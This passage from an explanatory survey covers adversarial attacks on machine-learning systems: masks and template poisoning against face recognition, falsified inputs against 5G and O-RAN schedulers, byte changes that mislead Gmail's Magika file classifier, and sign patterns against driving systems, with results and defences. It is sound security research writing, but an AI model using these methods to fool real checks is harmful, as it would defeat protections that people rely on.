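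An idealised calculation shows how hard that is. Suppose the program treats two embeddings as a match if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.35, and that all the enrolled people's embeddings are at right angles to each other. The squares of the master face's cosines with these embeddings can't add up to more than 1. Each match adds at least 0.35², or about 0.12, to that sum, so the master face can match at most eight people, however many have enrolled. Real embeddings aren't all at right angles, but training does push different people's embeddings apart.

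The failed master-face models could still help an attacker who has an insider. Training had often pulled faces with the trigger close to one another, so they matched each other even though they didn't match normal faces.

### An attack that needs no backdoor

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, keep the insider but leave every model clean. In their attack, FIBA, the insider enrols wearing a patterned mask over the eye area, and other people later wear a copy. The mask covers the features that embedding models rely on most and puts the same pattern in their place. The search for the pattern p is:

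max over p of the average, over other people x, of similarity( f(x wearing p), f(insider wearing p) )

In ordinary impersonation, only the attacker wears the pattern, which has to imitate the insider's bare face. In FIBA, the attacker and the insider both wear it, so it only has to make their faces look alike to the embedding model. Chen, Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on five models that they hadn't used to design the pattern. On the dataset where ordinary impersonation did worst, it succeeded 0.2 to 14 percent of the time, while FIBA succeeded 96 to 99 percent of the time.

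Five people then enrolled and five others tried to pass as them, all wearing printed patterns. The table shows how many of the 25 pairings each commercial face service accepted.

| Service | Accepted, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 24 |
| Face++ | 24 |
| Alibaba | 14 |
| Tencent | 8 |
| Huawei | 2 |

The researchers also tried three face recognition devices with liveness checks, allowing up to three attempts to adjust the pattern. A HikVision device accepted all 25 combinations and a MoreDian device accepted 5. For a SenseTime device, the paper gives both 13 out of 25 and 42 percent, which don't agree. When the attackers also wore an ordinary face mask, all three devices accepted every combination. With the mask on, little of the real face was visible, so these figures don't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the face.

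Le Roux and colleagues tested FIBA in their 20 pipelines, where it survived 22 to 26 percent of the time. This is slightly better than the small patch with a backdoored embedding model, so an attacker with an insider may gain little from also poisoning that model. However, FIBA's mask is larger and more conspicuous than the patch.

FIBA makes the enrolment step more important than the training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues surveyed 73 users of face recognition and found that enrolment was rarely supervised, giving the example of a university where students upload their own photos. The researchers recommend checking for patches and liveness at enrolment, and asking people to remove face masks before verification. Retraining a model to resist the pattern worked less well, because the model soon lost accuracy on ordinary faces.

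### Poisoning a template that updates itself

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems keep updating the template, the stored data that represents the user. When such a system accepts a new picture, it may add that picture's embedding to the template. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, describes how an attacker can use these updates to get their own face accepted without an insider's help or any change to the models.

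The attacker starts with one photo of the owner and wears coloured glasses designed to move their own embedding towards the owner's. They aim for a picture that the program barely accepts, rather than a perfect imitation, with an embedding on the side of the owner's template nearest to their own. The program adds the picture, and the template moves slightly towards the attacker. They then make new glasses that disguise them a little less, and repeat until the program accepts them without glasses.

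In an example with invented numbers, all the embeddings lie on a line, with the owner's ten enrolled pictures at 0 and the attacker's bare face at 1.5. The program accepts any picture within 1.0 of the template's average, and the attacker places each new picture exactly at that limit. The first moves the average from 0 to 1/11, or about 0.09. The second moves it by another 1/12, and so on.

| Pictures added | Position of the latest one | New average | Distance to attacker's bare face | Distance to owner |
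|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

After seven pictures, the program accepts the attacker's bare face and still accepts the owner, who has no reason to suspect anything. If the program instead compared each new face with the nearest stored picture, one added picture would be enough, because the attacker's face is only 0.5 away from the picture at 1.00.

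Attacks also succeeded sooner against the nearest-picture rule than against the average rule in the experiments. The researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims on three face recognition models, and counted an attack as successful when the program accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. Against the average rule, 1 to 4 percent of attacks succeeded after one attempt, 9 to 20 percent after three, and 77 to 97 percent after ten. Against the nearest-picture rule, 38 to 61 percent succeeded after one attempt. Overall, the researchers report success in more than 70 percent of white-box cases with fewer than ten attempts.

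Attackers who had to design the glasses on a different model succeeded only about 15 percent of the time. They usually failed at the start, because the program never accepted a picture. The researchers added the glasses to photos digitally, and real glasses would be harder to control. This attack needs more precision than ordinary impersonation because each picture has to map to a particular part of the embedding space.

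Some products update this way. According to Apple's 2017 security guide, which Lovisotto and colleagues cite, Face ID can add a good-quality picture after a successful match. They didn't attack Face ID. Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password before updating, which would stop an attacker who doesn't know it.

The researchers also propose detecting the attack by comparing the directions of consecutive template updates. The attacker's pictures all pull the template in roughly the same direction, while the owner's usually vary more. This check caught more than 99 percent of attacks by the second added picture, but it would wrongly flag about 5 to 8 percent of legitimate updates. Glasses, especially sunglasses, caused the most false alarms because pictures of an owner wearing them also pull the template repeatedly in one direction.

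## How can a 5G network's learned resource allocation be misled?

A 5G base station divides limited power, time and spectrum among many phones, so it's harder to tell whether an attack worked than with a face check, which ends in a yes or no. An attacker who misleads the station's models may make it exceed a limit, slow down particular phones or waste capacity. Published attacks have done all three, but almost always in simulation.

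### What the models decide

Power allocation sets how strongly the base station transmits to each phone. More power gives one phone a clearer signal but interferes with the others, and the station has a fixed total to share. Scheduling decides which phones the station serves in each short time slot. Network slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different service guarantees. One slice might carry video, another remote driving, and a third readings from thousands of sensors.

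Ordinary optimisation can solve these problems, but often too slowly. A station with several antennas can serve several phones on the same piece of spectrum at once, as long as they don't interfere too much. If it can pick up to four phones out of 8, it has 162 possible groups to compare. That rises to 2,516 with 16 phones and about 679,000 with 64. The station would have to repeat the comparison for every block of spectrum before the time slot ends. A trained model skips the search and gives an approximate answer quickly.

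Power allocation has the same problem, because the phones may have moved by the time an optimiser finishes (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*, 2022). The model studied in that paper needs only the phones' positions, while the optimiser needs measurements of every radio channel.

By 2026, learned models were choosing data rates in commercial networks, as in Ericsson's work with SoftBank. This is a narrower task than dividing a base station's power or choosing which phones to serve. RRM-GPT handles the whole scheduling decision, but it is a research model, as are all the models attacked in the studies below.

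### Pushing a station over its power limit

Manoj and colleagues published their first attack on power allocation in 2021. They simulated four square cells, each with five phones and a station that can transmit at 500 milliwatts in total. The model receives the two coordinates of each of the 20 phones, 40 numbers in all, and returns the power for each phone in one cell. It learned from 329,000 examples that a conventional optimiser had solved.

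The attacker shifts the positions x by a small δ, chosen to raise the total power as much as possible:

max over δ in S of p₁(x + δ) + p₂(x + δ) + … + p₅(x + δ)

The attack succeeds if the total power exceeds 500 milliwatts, which is more than the station can deliver. The search uses the same gradient methods as attacks on photos, but applies them to the total power instead of the loss.

On unaltered positions, the models stayed within the limit in all 500 test cases. When the attack shifted the phones' positions by up to 28 centimetres, the larger of two models exceeded the limit in 85 percent of cases with one method of combining the antennas' signals and 90 percent with another. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 86 percent.) Random shifts of the same size caused violations in 8 or 9 percent of cases.

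These figures are for attacks with white-box access. An attack built on the smaller model and used against the larger one succeeded 25 percent of the time with the first signal method and 9 percent of the time with the second, which was no better than random shifts.

The researchers kept the shifts small so that a station couldn't distinguish them from ordinary satellite positioning errors, which are often a couple of metres. But if random shifts of 28 centimetres sometimes make the model fail, ordinary errors of a metre or two would probably make it fail more often, with no attacker involved. An operator would have to fix that before using the model.

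### What rescaling can repair

The simplest fix is to scale all the powers down by the same factor until they fit the limit. The table shows an example with invented numbers, in milliwatts.

| Phone | Correct allocation | Model's output under attack | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 225 | 180 |
| 2 | 80 | 150 | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 120 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | 140 | 75 | 60 |
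| Total | 500 | 625 | 500 |

The model's output totals 625 milliwatts, 125 over the limit, so the station multiplies every value by 0.8. This brings the total down to the 500 milliwatt limit but doesn't correct how the power is divided among the phones. Phone 5 gets 60 milliwatts instead of 140, while phone 1 gets three times what it should.

How much speed phone 5 loses depends on s, the strength of its signal relative to interference and noise. The phone can achieve roughly log₂(1 + s) bits per second for each hertz of spectrum. If s was 7 and the interference stays the same, cutting the power from 140 to 60 lowers s to 3, and the rate falls from 3 to 2, a loss of one third.

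Manoj and colleagues tested rescaling in 2022 against an attacker who tries to reduce the network's capacity instead of breaking the limit. Without an attack, total capacity was at least 50 bits per second per hertz half the time. Under the strongest attack, which moved phones by up to 71 centimetres, it reached that level only 18 percent of the time, and the median fell by about a tenth. Rescaling recovered only part of the loss, even though the researchers scaled the powers to the total of the correct allocation, which a real station wouldn't know.

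A 10 percent loss is much less alarming than a 90 percent failure rate. If a station's ordinary code enforces the power limit, it would mainly risk the smaller loss, although individual phones could lose far more than the average.

### Training the power model on altered positions

The 2022 paper also tests adversarial training, which means training the model on altered inputs paired with the correct answers. The table shows how often the allocation exceeded the limit, in percent. "Simple" and "interference-aware" are the two ways of combining the antennas' signals. The last column covers the paper's two multi-step attacks.

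| Model and signal method | Largest shift | Random shifts | Strongest attack | Multi-step attacks after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, interference-aware | 28 cm | under 5 | 58 | up to 13 |
| Large, interference-aware | 28 cm | 18 | 91 | 20–25 |
| Small, simple | 42 cm | under 2 | 48 | under 1.5 |
| Large, simple | 42 cm | 15 | 96 | 12–18 |

After this training, random shifts no longer caused any failures, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unaltered positions, so the training is worthwhile even for an operator who expects no attack. But the larger model still failed in up to a quarter of cases. Manoj and colleagues computed the altered positions only once, using the undefended model. Recomputing them as the new model learned might have worked better.

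### False channel measurements from other phones

*FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on scheduling in which a group of malicious users falsify only their own phones' channel state information.

Their target is an open-source scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out decisions and receives a score, the reward, for each one. The reward for one time slot is:

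reward = sum over the chosen phones of (rate now ÷ average rate so far)

Dividing the amount a phone could receive now by its average makes the scheduler fairer. Serving a phone that could receive 10 units and has averaged 10 adds 1 to the reward. Serving one that could receive only 6 but has averaged 2 adds 3, so the scheduler favors the second phone. One part of the model proposes groups of phones, and another estimates each group's future reward and picks the group with the highest estimate.

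The attackers have a copy of the trained model but don't know the other phones' measurements. Earlier attacks relied on intercepting those measurements, which phones often report unencrypted. In many systems, though, the base station measures a known signal sent by the phone, so an eavesdropper elsewhere can't see the result. The attackers can still distort the signals from their own phones.

The stolen model helps them guess the rest. It contains the average and spread of every input from its training, which it uses to put new inputs on a common scale. In the main tests, the attackers assume that each victim's values lie within one and a half standard deviations of the average. They then borrow a technique from software verification that carries whole ranges of values through a neural network and computes guaranteed limits on its output. Their search is:

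min over c of U(c)

Here c stands for the attackers' false measurements. U(c) is an upper limit on the value the scheduler could assign to any group containing a victim, whatever the victim's true measurements are within the assumed range. When that limit is low, the scheduler tends to leave the victims out. The attackers do this calculation once and keep using the same false measurements, even as the victims move.

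Le and colleagues simulated phones moving at a jogging pace within 300 metres of a station. With eight phones, four of them malicious, FGGM reduced the worst-served victim's data rate by 70 percent, from 88.5 to 26.6 megabytes per second. A similar attack that used random samples of the victims' possible measurements instead of guaranteed limits on them reduced the rate to 52.3. With sixteen phones, eight of them malicious, FGGM reduced the worst-served victim's rate by 46 percent.

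Half the phones is a large share for an attacker to control. When the attacker controlled just one of the sixteen phones, the victims were only 9.5 percent slower than if that phone had sent random measurements.

Even random false measurements were harmful. When four of eight phones sent them, the learned scheduler did no better than one that chose phones at random. Across a range of settings with eight phones, the learned scheduler picked victims about 17.5 percent of the time under random false measurements and 13.8 percent under FGGM. Much of the damage therefore doesn't require a stolen model, perhaps partly because the scheduler had received no adversarial training.

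An operator who monitored only the score that the scheduler was trained to maximise might not notice the attack. In the larger simulation, FGGM made the division of service clearly less equal but had no visible effect on that score.

False measurements can also mislead schedulers that use no learned model. Le and colleagues cite a 2022 attack in which a few phones misled a scheduler that follows hand-written rules. Replacing the model with ordinary code wouldn't solve the problem if the code trusted the same measurements.

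### A malicious app inside the controller

In O-RAN, an attacker with a malicious xApp that can write to the controller's shared database may be able to alter the measurements after they reach the network.

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, tested this on a small working network with real radio transmissions. The station sends data at the highest rate it can unless the target xApp detects jamming, in which case the station adapts the rate to the conditions. The malicious xApp makes a jammed signal look clean, so the station keeps sending too fast and many blocks of data arrive damaged.

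The researchers built two versions of the detector. One uses a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's frequencies over ten milliseconds, and the other uses four ordinary performance measurements, such as the error rate, over fifteen time windows. The attacker knew each model completely. With the largest perturbation, accuracy fell from 98 to 0 percent for the spectrogram version and from 97.9 to 3.7 percent for the other. Smaller perturbations were also visible in the spectrograms, but no person normally checks them.

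The researchers sent data from a phone to the station for 90 seconds without jamming and another 90 seconds with strong jamming. Throughput fell and block errors rose during the jamming. They report these effects as curves, not as average losses, so it's hard to compare them with the effects of the simulated attacks.

The one-step gradient attack did slightly more damage than the stronger five-step one. Chiejina and colleagues suggest that the extra steps took too long, since the malicious xApp has to alter the newest data before the detector reads it. The whole cycle took about 546 milliseconds with spectrograms and 56 milliseconds with performance measurements. The attack that works best on a stored dataset may therefore not work best against a running network.

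An earlier, similar-sounding paper from an overlapping team provides weaker evidence about networks. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the xApps in a laboratory O-RAN system but simulated the radio network in MATLAB. Their detector distinguished between types of interference, each with its own remedy. On simulated signals, the attack reduced its accuracy from 99.9 percent to zero. The station then applied the wrong remedies, which reduced capacity and increased data loss.

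### The distillation defence

Chiejina and colleagues defended their detectors with distillation, in which one model learns from another's probabilities. A classifier first produces a score z for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ sum over j of exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest score. If the scores are 4 for "jammed" and 0 for "clean", the probability of jamming is 98 percent at T = 1 and 60 percent at T = 10. The researchers trained one model at a high temperature, then trained a second model of the same size mainly to match the first model's less extreme probabilities. They hoped this would make the second model less sensitive to small changes.

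It restored accuracy under attack to 96 percent for spectrograms and 98.3 percent for performance measurements. Throughput and error rates also returned to near normal. Adversarial training did worse, but the researchers trained only on perturbations of size 0.02 and tested on sizes up to 0.1, so the comparison wasn't very fair.

Distillation may well fail against other attacks. Manoj and colleagues had already listed it in 2022 among the defences that researchers had defeated. Chiejina and colleagues showed that it stops two gradient-based attacks, but they left stronger ones, including an attack by Carlini and Wagner, for future work. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose an attack other than the two they tested.

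Restricting what the malicious xApp can write to the database would stop this attack without changing the model. Ngo, Raveendranathan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks*, recommend limiting each app to the functions, cells, data and time period it has declared.

### Spoofed radio signals

An attacker without an app on the controller could try to influence its models by radio. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues consider fake phones and jammers that distort what an allocation xApp observes. Fake phones can request spectrum, claim false locations or send misleading signals, and anyone can build one from a programmable radio.

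The policy infiltration attack takes small gradient steps until the model's decision changes. The xApp then gives blocks of spectrum to the wrong users.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is a fuller version for networks that serve vehicles. In its simulations, attacks cut data rates by up to 40 percent and raised delays by up to 150 percent. The worst effects were on services such as remote driving, which need quick and reliable delivery. The paper describes one result both as a 77.74 percent reduction in packets delivered and as a 77.74 percent packet loss, which are the same only if the network normally loses no packets.

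The simulated attacker has full access to the model, which Ergu and colleagues justify partly as an insider threat. The algorithm calculates changes to the model's channel data, but an attacker using radio would still have to produce those exact values with a transmitter, which distance, movement and other people's phones would make difficult. An insider who can edit the data directly wouldn't have this problem, but also wouldn't need fake phones.

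### Jamming the feedback a model learns from

If a model keeps learning while in use, an attack can change what it learns. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulate a jammer that corrupts the reward of a model managing three network slices. This is poisoning in the strict sense because the model updates itself on the corrupted reward, even though the attacker never touches the training data or the software.

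In each time slot, the model decides which slices to serve. The broadband slice needs 5 blocks of spectrum, the low-latency slice 3 and the sensor slice 1. The reward for the slot is:

reward = sum of the weights of the slices served successfully − 2 × (number of slices in violation)

A slice is in violation if its average data rate over the last 20 slots is too low, or if the station has successfully served too few of its requests. The station must successfully serve at least 85 percent of requests for broadband, 95 percent for low latency and 80 percent for sensors.

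In the simulation, the three weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If all three slices have requests and everything goes well, the reward is 1.3. If jamming blocks the low-latency and sensor slices long enough to put both in violation, the reward drops to 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. The model can therefore receive a low reward for a good decision.

The jammer can disrupt at most 5 blocks at a time. It lacks access to the model's parameters, so it trains its own model by observing which slices transmit and detecting the short messages that phones send when a transmission fails. It learned to leave broadband mostly alone and jam the other two slices, probably because that causes more failures. Broadband has a request in 60 percent of slots, so jamming it would cause about 0.6 failures per slot. The other two have requests in 40 and 30 percent of slots and need only 4 blocks between them, so the jammer could disrupt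 both and cause about 0.7 failures per slot.

Violations rose sharply for those two slices but hardly at all for broadband. The low-latency slice is especially fragile because it makes only about eight requests in 20 slots, so one failure lowers its success rate to 87.5 percent, below the required 95.

After the jamming stopped, the model returned to its normal performance. Broadband recovered quickly, and the other slices took longer. Tashman and Cherkaoui plot the recovery but don't state how long it took. Part of the delay comes from their measure of violations, which counts a failed request against a slice for 20 slots even if the model recovers at once.

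The study doesn't clearly distinguish the harm caused by bad learning from the harm caused by jamming itself. The station has 11 blocks and the three slices need only 9, so it could normally serve them all. A hand-written rule that serves every request would do well without jamming, but it would also suffer when a jammer blocked the transmissions. To measure how much harm the corrupted reward adds, the researchers would need to jam such a rule, or a model that had stopped learning, and compare the results.

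Corrupting the training data could cause more lasting damage. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite *How to Poison an xApp*, in which poisoned data let an attacker manipulate the decisions of xApps trained by reinforcement learning. They also cite *Rogue Cell*, in which a malicious cell in a network shared by several operators reports false performance figures to gain more spectrum. That attacker has a commercial motive, unlike one who only wants to disrupt service.

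### What each attacker must control

The attacks differ greatly in how much access they need.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted positions | The positions of all phones, as the model receives them | The whole model and the true positions | Simulation |
| False channel measurements (FGGM) | Up to half of the phones competing for the same spectrum | The trained model, but not the victims' measurements | Simulation |
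| Malicious xApp (2023) | An app that can write to the shared database | The whole model | Laboratory controller with a simulated radio network |
| Malicious xApp (2024) | An app that can write to the shared database | The whole model | Laboratory network with real radio signals |
| Spoofed signals | Fake phones or jammers | The whole model | Simulation |
| Jammed feedback | A transmitter that can jam 5 of 11 blocks | Which slices transmit, and when they fail | Simulation |

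All but the last of these attackers need a copy of the model. An insider or a supplier might have one, but an ordinary customer of a commercial network wouldn't. An operator who uses an open-source model makes it easier for anyone to get one. Without the model, an outsider could still jam the network or send random false measurements, but both would also disrupt a network that uses no AI.

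## When does a fooled model make the whole system fail?

After a model makes a mistake, the rest of the program may act on it, correct it or ignore it, depending largely on the surrounding code. Outsiders rarely get to examine that code. For the Microsoft study *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), however, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users.

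Researchers found that vulnerabilities often lay in the hand-written code that combined the outputs of several models. More accurate models don't fix this kind of flaw. Suppose a face check averages a match score and a liveness score, and accepts anyone whose average is above 0.6. A printed photo of the account holder scores 0.95 for the match and 0.30 for liveness. Both models are right, because the photo shows the account holder and isn't a live person. But the average is 0.625, so the program lets the attacker in. Requiring each score to pass its own threshold would prevent this.

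When one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models received data outside the range they could handle. An attacker who exploited this could compromise the whole system. Even accidental invalid inputs made later steps behave unpredictably, which revealed information that could help an attacker. The checks meant to keep out invalid inputs were often less robust than the models they protected.

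Stored data made some flaws last longer. When later code depended on an old model's outputs, engineers had to keep that model running until its replacement had processed enough data. A photo service that changes its embedding model could face the same delay, because it usually can't compare embeddings from different models.

But attackers seldom succeeded on their first try, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. Physical attacks on video also often worked in only some frames. Evtimov and colleagues describe this in general terms, without naming the product or counting the flaws, so their study can't show how common such problems are.

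### How a misrouted file got through Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed example by studying how Gmail checks attachments for malware.

Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail works in stages. A fast scan first looks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, the system identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. Magika, a neural network that Google has released publicly, is one of the tools that identify file types. Google reported that Magika let specialised document scanners check 11 percent more files than the older rules did.

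Gmail uses Magika's file-type labels to choose a scanner, so an attacker can avoid the right scanner by fooling Magika instead. If Magika labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, Gmail sends it to the scanner for Windows programs rather than the PDF scanner, which might have caught it.

Gmail was using the same parameters as the public version of Magika, so the researchers had white-box access. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses gradients to find the most influential bytes, tries new values for them, keeps the best change and repeats. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes misled Magika about 90 percent of the time. That test didn't require the altered files to still work.

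The researchers then changed only bytes that don't affect what a file does, such as those in comments. For seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word, 13 changed bytes misled Magika in 90 percent of cases. With more changes, the attack worked on every file. Even in a file several megabytes long, 13 bytes are almost 1 percent of what Magika reads.

The 90 percent figure is for Magika alone. Gmail blocked some files because of their extensions, and it seemed to send any file with a PDF extension to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. An attack also had to get past the signature scan and older file-type checks. To test the whole system, the researchers therefore needed a malicious PDF that common antivirus scanners didn't recognise. They removed its extension and altered it to mislead both Magika and the older checks. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled.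 They had the Gmail team's permission and didn't target any users.

In this proof of concept, the researchers describe one successful delivery and don't say how often the full attack would work. The missing extension might also prevent the recipient's computer from opening the file. The file opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

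### The defences tried on Magika

Nasr and colleagues next looked for a private version of Magika that would resist attacks built on the public one. They assumed an attacker would know the general design and the defence, have similar training data, and be able to train many substitute models.

| Defence | Result | How an attacker could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same design from a different random start | 10 changed bytes worked 35 percent of the time, down from about 90 | Build the attack on several substitutes at once |
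| Use a different architecture | Attacks transferred less often | Train substitutes with varied architectures |
| Read bytes from secret positions in the file | Attacks from a single substitute transferred much less often | Train many substitutes that read from different positions, which raised success above 90 percent |
| Adversarial training | Resisted attacks up to the size used in training | Change more bytes |
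| Make the public model's gradients differ from the private model's | Attacks transferred less often, with little loss of accuracy | Train more substitutes in the same way |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | 50 changed bytes worked 20 percent of the time, even with 512 substitutes | Obtain the key and parameters, query the system many times, or change many more bytes |

Adversarial training was the only one of the first five defences that clearly reduced Magika's accuracy on unaltered files. Accuracy fell from 99 percent to 97 percent after training against 10-byte changes, and to under 90 percent after training against 15-byte changes. Even the drop to 97 percent would triple the number of unaltered files that Magika misidentified.

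Google deployed the scrambling defence. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block. This substitutes and mixes the bytes within the block, and the private model learns from the scrambled result. An attacker without the key can't easily tell how a change to the file will alter the model's input. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added more rounds. One round had little effect on accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file.

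This defence is designed to stop an attacker from using the public model to attack the private one. It doesn't stop someone who has the private model and its key, or someone with a large enough budget to learn from repeated queries. Attacks built on unrelated models might also transfer. Changing many bytes sometimes misled the model even when the changes were random.

The 20 percent figure for 50 bytes is useful for comparing defences but doesn't limit what an attacker can do. People don't inspect a file's bytes, so an attacker has little reason to stop at 50. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file.

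### Why a car can stop for a sign its detector often misses

Studies of self-driving cars show how later steps can keep a model's errors from making the whole system fail. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from a detector. They filmed the altered signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, measured how often four detectors found them, and used those rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car also had a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, and software for planning and braking.

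The best attack fooled its detector about 71 percent of the time, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

The attacks worked best when the sign was far away and the car still had plenty of time to detect it. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles per hour. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the detector found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames. A tracker with the settings used in Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

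This protection largely disappeared when the researchers designed attacks for the whole car. The new attacks focused on the distances at which the car still had to decide whether to brake, and matched the sizes at which a moving camera would see the sign. The average violation rate rose from zero to around 70 percent, with results between 10 and 100 percent depending on the attack, detector and speed. One attack's success against its detector rose only from 41 to 62 percent, but at 35 miles per hour the car went from never running the stop sign to always running it.

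In another test, a simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an existing T-shirt design, patterned to hide people from detectors, in 47 percent of runs on average. A redesigned shirt raised this to 82 percent. The original shirt often hid the wearer at the distances where the car needed to brake. All these attacks assumed white-box access to the detector, and the simulated car had no second sensor, such as lidar, to check the camera's results.

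### Why it is easier to fake a sign than to hide one

Commercial cars proved harder to fool than academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four recent car models past altered stop signs and speed limit signs in an empty rooftop car park. They built the attacks on public detectors, without access to the cars' models. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, it succeeded every time, hiding a stop sign from the same car model. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average success rate of 52 percent when attacks were transferred between academic models.

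One possible reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. The researchers showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to be detected only once. Suppose there are m such moments and an attack has a probability x of succeeding at each one. If the moments are independent:

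chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The table gives the results for five moments, in percent.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 67 |
| 50 | 3 | 97 |
| 80 | 33 | 99.97 |
| 95 | 77 | Almost 100 |

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measurements of published attacks. One hiding attack fooled its detector in 87 percent of frames but would have hidden the sign from a car with memory on only 45 percent of approaches. A faking attack from the same earlier paper fooled the detector about a third as often but would have succeeded on 88 percent of approaches.

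Memory can't fully explain the road test results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably also mattered.

Fake signs have since fooled commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that detectors classify as traffic signs. Two commercial cars identified the patterns as a speed limit sign or a children-crossing sign in 97 percent of runs. Only 21 percent of people shown the stop-sign versions took them for real stop signs.

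The researchers judged success in the real cars by what appeared on the dashboard or central display, so these tests don't show whether the cars would have braked. In a separate simulation, a car stopped for the new fake stop sign in all ten trials, but never for fakes made with earlier methods. The new sign worked better mainly because the detector recognised it from farther away, which gave the car time to react.

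### When other code overrules the model

A system can also correct an error by comparing the model's output with other information. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this on three open-source driving programs in a simulator. They added printed patterns to the scene to try to make the cars stop or steer the wrong way. They knew the models' parameters but designed the attacks without considering the rest of the code.

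Attacks meant to stop the car worked on all three programs. Steering attacks misled the models in TCP and NEAT but didn't make either car leave its lane. Both programs compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers turned this rule off, the attack succeeded in TCP but still failed in NEAT, probably because NEAT's controller, which turns the planned path into steering commands, smoothed out the error.

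The GPS rule checks the car's direction but not whether it has a good reason to stop, so it doesn't protect against an attack that makes the car stop in the right lane. A designer can't simply block unexpected stops either, because the car may need to brake for something that isn't on its map.

Some systems have no second source of information. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small research cars that steer using one camera and one neural network. When they projected false lane lines onto the road, the cars' steering changed sharply. Their other attacks required someone to have already broken into the car's software, so those results are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

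Combining information over time can smooth out random errors, but it doesn't help much if the errors are consistent. Errors that grow steadily, for example, look like real movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, a 2026 study of driving systems, describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose appearance changes with the viewing angle. In one example, the estimated position of the camouflaged object was wrong by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 metres in successive frames. The object therefore appeared to be moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard.

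An attacker can also keep changing what the car's camera sees. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which another vehicle tries to divert a self-driving car from its route. The attacking vehicle has to influence the car over many rounds of perception, planning and steering, whereas a fake sign may need to work only once.

### What this suggests for photo services and 5G

The driving results suggest that it matters how often an attack has to succeed. Suppose someone alters ten photos of themselves so that each has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a match in a face search. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten avoid a match is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. But the same model checks every photo, so the results would be related and the true chance could be much higher. An attacker who wants to put one wrong face into someone's group, however, needs to succeed only once.

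The order of the steps also matters. If a photo service fails to detect a face, its later steps never process that face. Similarly, when Magika misidentified a file, the file didn't reach the right scanner. But someone trying to pass an identity check has to get past every model.

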